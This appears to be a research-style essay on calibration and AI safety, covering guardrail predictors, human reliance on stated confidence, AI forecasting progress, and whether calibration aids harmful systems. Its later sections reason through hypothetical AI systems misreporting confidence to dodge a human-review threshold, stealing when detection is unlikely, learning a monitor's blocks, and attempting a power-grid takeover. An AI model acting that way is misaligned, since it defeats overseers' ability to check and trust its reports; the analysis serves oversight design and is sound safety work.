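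In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose separating prediction from action. Their Scientist AI would explain and predict without pursuing goals in the world. To keep it from pursuing goals, they suggest using a training objective that doesn't depend on its interactions with the world, or limiting it to hypothetical questions. It could then check the actions a separate AI agent proposes, blocking any whose estimated probability of causing harm exceeds a limit.

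Probability theory offers a way to make such a guard cautious. Suppose that the predictor considers a list of hypotheses about the world and starts by giving the true one a probability of at least $w$. If it updates correctly, the chance that this probability ever falls below $\delta w$ is at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the guard never underestimates the risk if it uses the highest estimate among all hypotheses that remain above that level:

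$$P_{\text{true}}(\text{harm}) \le \max_{h:\,P(h\mid\text{data})\ge\delta w} P(\text{harm}\mid h).$$

With $w$ at 10% and $\delta$ at 1%, the guard has to consider every hypothesis with a probability of 0.1% or more. Suppose one hypothesis has a probability of 99.9% and implies that an action is harmless, while another has a probability of 0.1% and implies a 90% chance of disaster. The average risk is 0.09%, below a limit of 1%, but the cautious guard blocks the action because the highest estimate is 90%.

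The drawback is that even a far-fetched hypothesis can block an action if its probability is above 0.1%. The guarantee also requires that the list of hypotheses include the true one and that updating be exact, which is impractical for a rich model of the world. The predictor needs a definition of harm too. If that definition leaves out something people would hate, the predictor can allow it even when it is perfectly calibrated about the action's effects.

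### Does this kind of uncertainty also raise capabilities?

A developer who cared only about usefulness would want a system to be uncertain about its objective, up to a point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that the robot in the off-switch game produces the most value when its uncertainty matches what the evidence justifies, because an overconfident robot does things people don't want and an underconfident one is ineffective. Correcting overconfidence therefore makes the robot both more useful and easier to stop.

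Beyond that point, extra doubt strengthens the robot's incentive to wait but lowers the value it produces, and the loss is steeper when it has more actions to choose from. *The Veto Variable* summarises later work by Smitha Milli and colleagues, which similarly found that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that acts on their inferred preferences can serve them better than one that follows their instructions literally. Companies have little commercial reason to make robots more obedient than is most useful, so safety research could add the most here.

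The results of the reward-model experiments are mainly commercially useful. The cautious rules that reduced exploitation also improved answers by up to about 75%, so a company might adopt them for quality alone. Coste and colleagues measured how well the answers satisfied a judge and didn't test whether the model reasoned better or knew more, so the gain isn't evidence of greater general capabilities.

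Scientist AI would raise capabilities more directly if it worked. Bengio and colleagues say one of its main uses would be to help researchers build even smarter AI systems. They argue that this would be safer than using AI agents for the same work.

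## Do people oversee a system better when it reports its confidence?

Reported confidence improves oversight when people understand it and have a better option than accepting the answer. In experiments, much of the information in a model's probabilities doesn't reach readers, and people sometimes make better decisions when shown something other than the calibrated number.

A system that reports its confidence could help people decide when to step in. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says in *Key Takeaways for “Key Concepts in AI Safety”*, its summary of Rudner and Toner's brief, that good uncertainty estimates can make people less likely to rely on wrong outputs. Woodside and Hendrycks make a comparison with a chemical plant, where workers ignore dials they can't trust. This comparison assumes that workers can tell a faulty dial from a sound one and know what to do when a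 reading changes. A chatbot also has to put its probability into words, and readers have to judge from those words how confident it is before they decide what to do.

### What readers learn from a model's words

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared three models' internal probabilities that their answers were right with the estimates of 301 readers. Each reader saw questions with a model's answer and explanation, but not its probability, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers picked questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right.

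The table shows how well each estimate separated right answers from wrong ones when readers saw the models' ordinary explanations.

| Model | Questions | AUROC, model's probability | AUROC, readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | Short answer | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Readers did only slightly better than guessing at telling which answers were wrong, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations didn't convey it. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible causes. People who rate answers during training may prefer long, convincing explanations, or a model that has produced an answer may then generate whatever text best fits it.

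The researchers then had the models begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the explanation. Readers were more confident in an answer when the opening expressed more certainty. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, so a long explanation can partly offset an expression of doubt. Longer explanations didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones (AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only an answer and a statement of certainty).

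Ordinary phrases also don't correspond to fixed probabilities. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, which would fit 25 responses per phrase, so the difference between "pretty" and "fairly" may be chance. A developer who wants readers to treat an answer as 70% likely would still have to test the wording on people.

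Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses whose stated certainty matched the model's probability, to simulate a system that chooses its wording well. For these responses, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. UC Irvine (2025), announcing the study's journal publication, says such changes help users "better distinguish fact from fiction". The changes helped readers judge the model's answers, but readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve.

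The readers usually couldn't improve on the model's answers. They agreed with the model in 82% of their responses, and when they overruled it they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar result from 2020 by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy. In that study, displaying confidence helped people trust a model to the right degree but wasn't enough to improve joint decisions, which also depended on whether the person knew things the model didn't.

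This finding is less discouraging for safety than it looks, because readers in the quiz had to choose an answer, whereas an overseer can often refuse, wait or call an expert. Stopping a doubtful payment takes much less knowledge than working out the correct one. The quiz therefore probably understates how much good confidence reports help an overseer who can stop the system.

### Putting doubt in the right place

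Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested whether expressions of doubt change what people do. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, a search assistant based on a language model. Four of the eight answers were wrong. For some participants, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For others, the hedge was impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

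Participants got 63.9% of the questions right when they saw AI answers without hedges, 72.8% with first-person hedges, and 67.9% with impersonal hedges. The gain from impersonal hedges was too small to rule out chance. People who saw no AI answers did best, at 74.2%.

The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than plain ones. Participants therefore did better only because they became more cautious, which helps when half the answers are wrong. The next table shows participants' accuracy on plain and hedged answers in the two groups that saw hedges. The last column is calculated from the others.

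| Hedge | AI right: plain | AI right: hedged | AI wrong: plain | AI wrong: hedged | Hedge helps if more than this share of hedged answers is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% | 26% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% | 43% |

A first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. Hedging therefore improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than 3.0/(3.0 + 8.4), or 26%, of the time. This threshold is rough because the figures come from an exploratory analysis of only eight questions.

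By these figures, if a system is right 90% of the time and hedges at random, its hedges would make people about 1.9 points less accurate. If it is calibrated and hedges only the answers it gives 60% confidence, 40% of those answers are wrong, and the hedges would make people about 1.6 points more accurate. Calibration helps here because the developer can use the system's confidence to choose which answers to hedge, even though the reader never sees a number.

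First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, with average willingness falling from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. Yet people who saw the hedges answered more questions correctly. A company that tracks how often customers return could conclude that the hedges were a mistake.

### When exaggerated confidence leads to better decisions

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) found that people can do better when a system overstates its confidence. Participants judged which period a painting came from, which city a photo showed, whether a comment was sarcastic, or how much a person earned. They gave a first answer, saw advice with a confidence level, and could then change it. The advice was the average answer of earlier participants, which stood in for an AI model and was roughly calibrated (expected calibration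 error 0.074).

| Task | People alone | People after advice | The advice itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90.1% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% |
| Income | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% |

On every task, people would have done better by simply copying the advice. The researchers used these data to model how people respond to advice, then searched for the confidence display that would make their final answers most accurate. They considered displays of the form

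$$\text{displayed confidence}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha A+\beta)}},$$

where $A$ is the logarithm of the odds that the advice is right, according to its original confidence. Setting $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ leaves the confidence unchanged. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=1$, a 60% confidence appears as 80% and 90% appears as 96%. The best setting had a large $\beta$, so even weak advice looked fairly confident. This display spoils calibration but keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so discrimination stays the same.

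In new experiments with 50 people per task, the exaggerated display improved final accuracy on nearly all tasks. When two of the tasks were repeated in Britain, the overall gain was 5.2 points. The gains were largest where the advice was most accurate.

This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues' study, in which participants did better when the system expressed more doubt. But that system was right only half the time, much less often than people working without it. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' study, the advice was more accurate than the people who received it. People relied too much on the system in the first study and too little in the second, and each display corrected that mistake. A designer needs to know how often the system is right to choose the correction, so calibration is still useful when designing the display.

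Exaggerating confidence is riskier when the purpose of oversight is to catch rare errors. If a rule sends every answer below 95% to a person, a 90% answer displayed as 96% won't be reviewed. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' model, people also adjust their answers most often when the advice is confident and wrong. The researchers acknowledge that their display can mislead people and say it isn't suitable for practical use. They didn't test experts or people who had become used to the system. Operators who discover that a dial reads high may start to discount it, which is the danger in Woodside and Hendrycks's comparison.

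### Does better calibration alone change what people do?

Nizri and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of calibration. They trained one network to forecast rain and another to predict whether borrowers would repay loans, then corrected the networks' probabilities. The correction reduced expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, while accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points. Participants saw 20 forecasts each. They rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity or approve the loan, then saw the actual outcome and rated their trust in the model.

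Calibration made no significant difference to trust and hardly changed how closely decisions followed the forecasts. The researchers had better results with a correction based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge risk. It describes the weight people give to a stated probability $p$ as

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

At $\gamma=0.71$, the value the researchers used for Americans, people treat 90% like 79%, 99% like 95% and 1% like 3.6%. A system therefore has to display about 90% to make a reader act as if the chance were 79%. When the researchers adjusted the calibrated forecasts this way, participants' decisions followed them significantly more closely in both experiments.

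People can agree more closely with a forecast without making better decisions, and the study didn't measure harm. It also doesn't refute the comparison with dials, because participants could hardly have noticed the faulty forecasts. If a forecast is right 80% of the time, its success rate over 20 cases typically varies by about nine points through luck alone, which is as large as the original calibration error for rain. However, participants did give the lowest trust ratings to forecasts paired with random outcomes.

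With enough feedback, people could in principle learn to correct for a system's miscalibrated confidence. *Learning to Trust* (2026) describes an experiment in which one confidence signal is systematically overconfident. An ideal reader would trust an answer only when its reported confidence was above about 75%, instead of the usual 50%, and could still tell right answers from wrong ones 97% of the time. Participants learned the outcome after every judgement, but an overseer who approves a medical referral or a software change may not find out for months whether it was a mistake.

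Factors other than the displayed confidence also affect whether people accept an AI's answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, yet got only 49.8% right after seeing its predictions. For each extra point of confidence in their own first answer, the odds that they would adopt conflicting advice fell by about 42%. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

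Specialists may use an AI's reported confidence better than the public does. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites 2020 research by Tschandl and colleagues in which medical diagnoses were more accurate when the AI's help included confidence scores. Most participants in the other experiments were members of the public working on unfamiliar questions, so those results may not apply to trained operators.

Woodside and Hendrycks also propose reports with more than one number. A model might give event A a 60% chance if event B happens and a 25% chance if it doesn't. If B has a 50% chance, a single calibrated figure for A would be 42.5%. With the fuller report, an overseer can see that A depends on B and try to find out whether B will happen before deciding.

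### Does reliable confidence lead people to check less?

If people trust a system's confidence, they may stop checking the answers it is sure about. One of Kim and colleagues' participants said, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time." In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI expressed high certainty. The AI's expressed certainty affected them more than whether its advice was correct.

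Kim and colleagues' data suggest that having an AI answer reduces checking far more than hedging the answer restores it. People reported searching the internet for 92.9% of the questions when they had no AI answers and 19.1% when they had plain ones, though some people with AI answers checked the supplied links instead. In the group that saw first-person hedges, people searched for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the plain ones.

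There was no sign that hedging some answers made people careless about the rest. In the two groups that saw hedges, people searched at rates of 23.0% and 19.2% when an answer was plain, compared with 19.1% for people who never saw a hedge. Kim and colleagues also cite a study of a music recommender by Radensky and colleagues, in which accurate confidence signals increased trust the most without encouraging too much reliance. Neither result is very reassuring. People who saw only eight questions with random hedges had no reason to think a plain answer was safe, and a bad song recommendation does little harm. People are more likely to become careless after months in which confident answers have nearly always been right.

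Checking less can also be sensible. Suppose a calibrated system gives 900 answers with 99% confidence and another 100 with 70% confidence. It makes 9 errors in the first group and 30 in the second. Suppose also that a reviewer catches 80% of the errors in the answers they read. The last column shows the results if conditions change and the error rate among the 99% answers rises to 5%.

| Reviewer's policy | Answers read | Errors missed, calibrated | Errors missed, after the change |
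|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything | 1,000 | 8 | 15 |
| Reads 100 at random | 100 | 36 | 69 |
| Reads only the 70% answers | 100 | 15 | 51 |

The confidence report clearly helps a reviewer who has time to read only 100 answers, even after the change. It might also help someone who could read all 1,000, because the selective policy would do as well if tiredness reduced their catch rate from 80% to about 62%. But an organisation might use the report to justify cutting a full review that was working. Missed errors would then rise from 8 to 15 in normal conditions, and to 51 after the change.

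A reviewer who reads only the 70% answers also can't tell that the 99% answers have become less reliable, because the 70% answers still contain 30 errors, as before. Checking a random 5% of the 99% answers as well would mean reviewing 45 more answers per thousand. Over 10,000 answers, the reviewer would expect to find about 4 errors in this sample if the system were still calibrated and about 18 if it were not.

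## Can better calibration make a system more dangerous?

Overseers can use a system's confidence estimates to decide what to check, but the system can also use them to decide what to do. Accurate probabilities help a system do better on average at almost any goal, so better calibration can make a harmful system more effective. It can also prevent accidents. Which effect matters more depends largely on whether people notice failed attempts at harm and can stop the system afterwards.

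The argument that calibration serves every goal is short. Suppose an action $x$ is worth $G_x$ if some event happens and $B_x$ if it doesn't. In one group of cases, the system gives the event a probability of $c$ and picks $x_c$, the action that looks best at that probability. The event actually happens at a rate of $a$. The system's average result is on the left:

$$a\,G_{x_c}+(1-a)\,B_{x_c}\;\le\;\max_x\left[a\,G_x+(1-a)\,B_x\right].$$

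The right side is what the system would get if it replaced $c$ with $a$. Correcting its confidence therefore never lowers its average payoff, provided the rate stays the same in new cases. A hospital and a blackmailer would value the outcomes differently, but the inequality holds for both.

### More solved problems from the same model

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, show how an estimate of success can stretch a computing budget. A language model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, so they estimate $\mu$, the share of attempts that would succeed. The chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-\mu)^k$, and attempt number $n$ adds

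$$\mu(1-\mu)^{n-1}.$$

A program can use each new attempt on the problem where it would help most. This works if something, such as a proof checker, can recognise a right answer.

Suppose a model has 400 attempts for 100 problems. Each attempt has a 90% chance of success on half of the problems and a 10% chance on the other half. The table shows how many problems the model solves when the program divides the attempts using different estimates.

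| Estimated chance of success | Attempts per easy problem | Attempts per hard problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every problem | 4 | 4 | 67.2 |
| 90% for easy, 80% for hard | 3 | 5 | 70.4 |
| 90% for easy, 10% for hard | 2 | 6 | 72.9 |

Half of all first attempts succeed, so the 50% estimate is perfectly calibrated, but it leads to the fewest solved problems because it is the same for every problem. The second set of estimates leads to more solved problems, even though it is badly overconfident about the hard ones. Correcting those estimates adds another 2.5 solved problems without any change to the model.

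Yang and colleagues trained a probe, a simple linear predictor based on a model's internal activations, to estimate $\mu$ before the model answered, and tested it on 500 mathematics problems. For the model Qwen3-8B, the probe's predictions of success within 64 attempts had a typical error of about 12 percentage points. Predictions based on knowing for certain whether one attempt was right had a typical error of about 39 points, because a single attempt can succeed or fail by luck.

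Allocating the computing budget according to the probe's estimates, or the model's stated confidence, solved more problems than splitting it evenly. "Capability calibration" requires an accurate estimate for each problem, so it includes discrimination, the ability to tell easier problems from harder ones. The experiment doesn't show how much calibration contributed alone. The result still supports the capability view, because the model solved more problems with the same computing power without getting better at any single attempt. An attacker could use the same method to choose which of a hundred networks to keep testing for weaknesses.

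### What makes a forecaster good

Forecasting is the clearest case of calibration as a capability, because a forecaster's output is a probability. Forecasters usually split the refinement term of the Brier score further, into uncertainty minus resolution. Uncertainty depends only on how evenly the outcomes are balanced. Resolution measures how well the forecasts sort events into groups with different outcome rates. In the rain example, uncertainty is 0.21 for both forecasters, but resolution is 0 for Forecaster A, who says 70% every day, and about 0.15 for Forecaster B.

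Leaderboards rank forecasters by overall score, so separate experiments have to show how much each part of that score has contributed to recent progress. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* (2026), a synthesis of research by the forecasting site Metaculus, describes one that isolates calibration almost completely by applying Platt scaling to finished AI forecasts. Platt scaling multiplies the logarithm of the odds by one constant and adds another, choosing both to fit past outcomes. It doesn't change which events look more likely than others, so any gain comes from calibration.

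Platt scaling improved the Brier score by 0.016 on a set of yes-or-no questions. In late 2025, leading models were improving by about 0.016 a year on a different set, ForecastBench, so the correction was equivalent to roughly a year of progress, as far as the two sets are comparable. But a developer can make this gain only once, because after the calibration error reaches 0, further progress has to come from better distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't.

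Language models fall short of good human forecasters mostly in discrimination, the ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) reports that adding a calibrator to Claude Sonnet 4 lowered its Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125 but raised its AUROC, which measures discrimination, only from 0.723 to 0.742. The human forecasts had a Brier score of 0.061 and an AUROC of 0.958. The calibrator therefore closed about a quarter of the gap in Brier score but less than a tenth of the gap in AUROC.

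Newer models do not always forecast better. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models questions from the prediction market Polymarket without news or search results. On questions about events after the models' training, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better), compared with 0.216 for always stating the average rate of "yes". No newer or more expensive Claude model was significantly better than the one it was compared with, and Opus 4.6 was significantly worse than Opus 4.1.

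The paper goes too far in concluding that better reasoning doesn't produce better forecasters. Its models couldn't look anything up, and reasoning helps more when there is evidence to reason about. In Metaculus's early tournaments, where AI forecasters could read the news, choosing a leading model made the biggest difference. The synthesis also cites a test in which removing search made a forecaster's Brier score 3.6 times as high.

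Calibration and discrimination often improve together. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that better forecasting models generally did better on both, and *CHAIN* (2026) found lower calibration error and higher resolution with its new forecasting method. Recalibration has helped forecasters, but the importance of search and the remaining gap in AUROC suggest that most of the progress came from learning more about each event.

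### How AI forecasters compare with people

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets.

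The result is consistent with equality but doesn't prove it. The superforecasters also made their predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, rejects the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* says AI has not matched them in the company's client work but acknowledges that the sample is small.

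On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In August, Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, had cautioned that such contests are more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head tests.

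Metaculus runs a stricter test, in which a team of its best AI forecasters and a team of ten professionals answer the same questions. The AI team trailed by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. By spring 2026, the gap was 1.25 points, too small to rule out chance. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points that summer, again not statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI, down from nine in spring.

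AI forecasters are therefore close to the best human forecasters on short-term questions with clear answers, but they may be worse at the questions governments ask, such as how a policy would change crime rates. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. The experts interviewed for the article thought they were still behind superforecasters on these questions.

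### Who gains from better forecasts?

Some safety researchers want better forecasts for political leaders. Hendrycks and Mazeika list leaders' awareness and prudence among the factors that affect the risk of accidents. Woodside and Hendrycks point to moments like the Cuban Missile Crisis, when leaders must decide quickly and a rash choice could be catastrophic. Forecasts could also discourage hasty releases by companies that wrongly believe a rival is ahead.

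But they call this research area "tentative", because it would be less useful for safety if it proved hard to pursue without also advancing general capabilities. They note the objection that prediction is the essence of intelligence, which would make such advances very hard to avoid. They are optimistic because forecasting skill and IQ are not strongly related in people, and because much of the work is engineering that doesn't change the underlying models.

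The AI forecasting systems of 2026 give some support to both sides. Most are general language models with added programs that search for evidence, split up questions and combine several forecasts. These programs don't alter the model, but an AI that searches well and checks its evidence is useful for many tasks besides forecasting.

So far, the clearest benefits have gone to whoever controls the forecasting system. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Apart from fees, traders there win only what other traders lose. Preseen's co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that hedge funds are usually the quickest buyers and that AI systems will soon dominate prediction markets, leaving little profit for ordinary traders. He also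 worries that Russia or China might have better systems.

Forecasts also have public uses. Mantic, another forecasting company, has worked for the British government, and a founder of FutureSearch expects customers to use forecasts to choose which medical treatments to fund. An epidemic forecast can help everyone who hears it, but a trader gains most from a share price forecast by keeping it secret. Traders can already profit from AI's good answers to ordinary questions, while public policy depends more on conditional questions, where AI's skill is unproven.

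Leaders could also trust the numbers too much. Woodside and Hendrycks mention Nassim Taleb's argument that reliance on forecasts creates a false sense of security and leaves people more exposed to rare disasters. A forecaster can be well calibrated over a thousand ordinary questions without ever facing the kind of event that matters most in a crisis.

### Does correcting a fixed model leave its capabilities unchanged?

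Woodside and Hendrycks answer the capability view by arguing that calibration research leaves capabilities unchanged by default, because many methods don't alter a finished model's accuracy. But corrected probabilities can improve results even when accuracy stays the same, as the site manager's savings showed, and the gain can be much larger when an agent acts on them repeatedly.

Consider an agent that bets on events at even odds and is right 60% of the time but gives each bet 70% confidence. The Kelly criterion, a standard rule for making money grow over many bets, says to stake a share of $2p-1$ of one's capital, where $p$ is the chance of winning. At 70% confidence the agent stakes 40%, and at 60% it stakes 20%. If it starts with \$1,000 and wins 60 of 100 bets, it ends with

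$$1000\times1.4^{60}\times0.6^{40}\approx 783$$

dollars when overconfident, and

$$1000\times1.2^{60}\times0.8^{40}\approx 7{,}490$$

dollars when calibrated. The agent makes the same predictions and has the same accuracy in both cases. A test of accuracy would find no capabilities externality, but the calibrated agent ends with almost ten times as much money, which it could spend on any goal.

Competitors already make such corrections without any safety motive. The Metaculus synthesis found that 38% of prize winners in one tournament limited how extreme their AI's forecasts could be. Winners who did this tended to score higher, probably because one very confident mistake can wipe out a season's gains.

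An agent gains less from correct probabilities if it doesn't act on them. Stair AI (2026), a company that sells tools for auditing agents, had 56 AI agents bet on the football World Cup. It reports that 68% of them would have made more money by sizing their bets to match their own stated probabilities, and that 24% of bets went against the outcome the agent's reasoning most supported. These figures come from a press release, but they fit the earlier finding that language models often don't act on their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer. Making agents follow their probabilities would make calibration more useful for both safety and profit.

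The reply about fixed models is stronger when the corrected confidence goes only to something that can stop the agent. If the betting agent plans with its own 70% while a separate monitor uses the corrected 60% to block oversized bets, the correction can prevent losses but can't lead to new bets. Even then, blocking bad bets makes the agent richer. If the agent learns which actions the monitor blocks, it may also work out the correction for itself.

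### Can a dishonest system be calibrated?

Calibration doesn't show what a system is trying to do. A system that plans to steal money could be perfectly calibrated about its chance of being caught, and it would then steal on the days when that chance was low.

Good calibration doesn't show that a system is reporting its actual confidence. Suppose a system states 90% confidence in each of 1,000 answers, but its internal estimate is 95% for 900 of them and 45% for the other 100. If those internal estimates are accurate, it gets 855 right in the first group and 45 in the second, for a total of 900. An auditor who compares stated confidence with results will find no calibration error, even though the system misreported its confidence every time and hid serious doubt about 100 answers.

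Woodside and Hendrycks treat honesty as a separate research area. They note that dishonesty may become a more viable strategy for models as they get better at it. Hendrycks and Mazeika list deception and the pursuit of power among the hazards of advanced AI. A system can also be honest but badly calibrated if it sincerely reports a confidence that is too high.

Rewarding a system with the Brier score gives it an incentive to report its confidence truthfully, but the incentive can be very weak. If its private estimate is $p$ and it reports $q$, its reward falls by $(q-p)^2$ on average. Suppose a rule sends every answer with less than 95% confidence to a person. To avoid review, a system could report 96% instead of 94%, which would reduce its average reward by 0.0004 points. Reporting 90% when its private estimate is 45% would reduce it by about 0.2 points, but this could still be worthwhile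 if the deception gains the system something more valuable.

A probe like the one Yang and colleagues trained offers a partial check, because it reads the model's activations instead of its words. If the probe predicts failure while the model claims 95% confidence, an overseer has a reason to investigate. But the probe is trained to predict success, not to detect what the model holds to be true, so the mismatch could mean that the model is hiding its doubt, or that its activations contain information the model doesn't use when it states its confidence.

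### Would an overconfident harmful system be safer?

A system with harmful aims might be easier to catch if it overestimated its chances of success. Suppose it has 100 opportunities to do something forbidden. Ten have a 90% chance of success and 90 have a 10% chance, and the system acts whenever it thinks success is more likely than failure. A calibrated system takes only the first ten, while an overconfident system that thinks each of the other 90 has a 60% chance takes all 100.

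| Average result | Calibrated | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Successes if nobody stops it | 9 | 18 |
| Failures if nobody stops it | 1 | 82 |
| Successes before the first failure | 5.9 | 0.2 |

If people shut the system down after its first failure, the calibrated version does about 27 times as much successful harm. This supports the view that calibration can make a system more dangerous. If nobody notices the failures, the overconfident system does twice as much, because it also tries the long shots. (The last row assumes that the opportunities come up in random order.)

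The comparison changes again if a failed attempt does damage. A failed theft may harm nobody, but a failed attempt to take over a power grid could cause a blackout. The overconfident system fails 82 times, and if even one of those failures could be irreversible, it is the more dangerous system. A calibrated system that expected to fail would not attempt the takeover, even if it didn't care about the people who depend on the grid.

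Most of the harm from overconfidence may also come from systems without harmful aims. Hua's example was an AI that builds a superintelligence after wrongly concluding that the result would be safe. Better calibration could prevent that mistake without necessarily helping anyone deceive or seize power.

How someone weighs these effects depends partly on how common they expect harmful aims to be. Suppose that calibrating a benign system prevents one unit of accidental harm, while calibrating a harmful system adds 99 units of deliberate harm. The effects balance if 1% of systems are harmful. The balance shifts in favour of calibration if it also prevents serious accidents that harmful systems would have caused.

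Leaving a system overconfident would be a poor defence because developers or the system itself might correct the problem. The system would then become more selective while people were still relying on its overconfidence to expose it.
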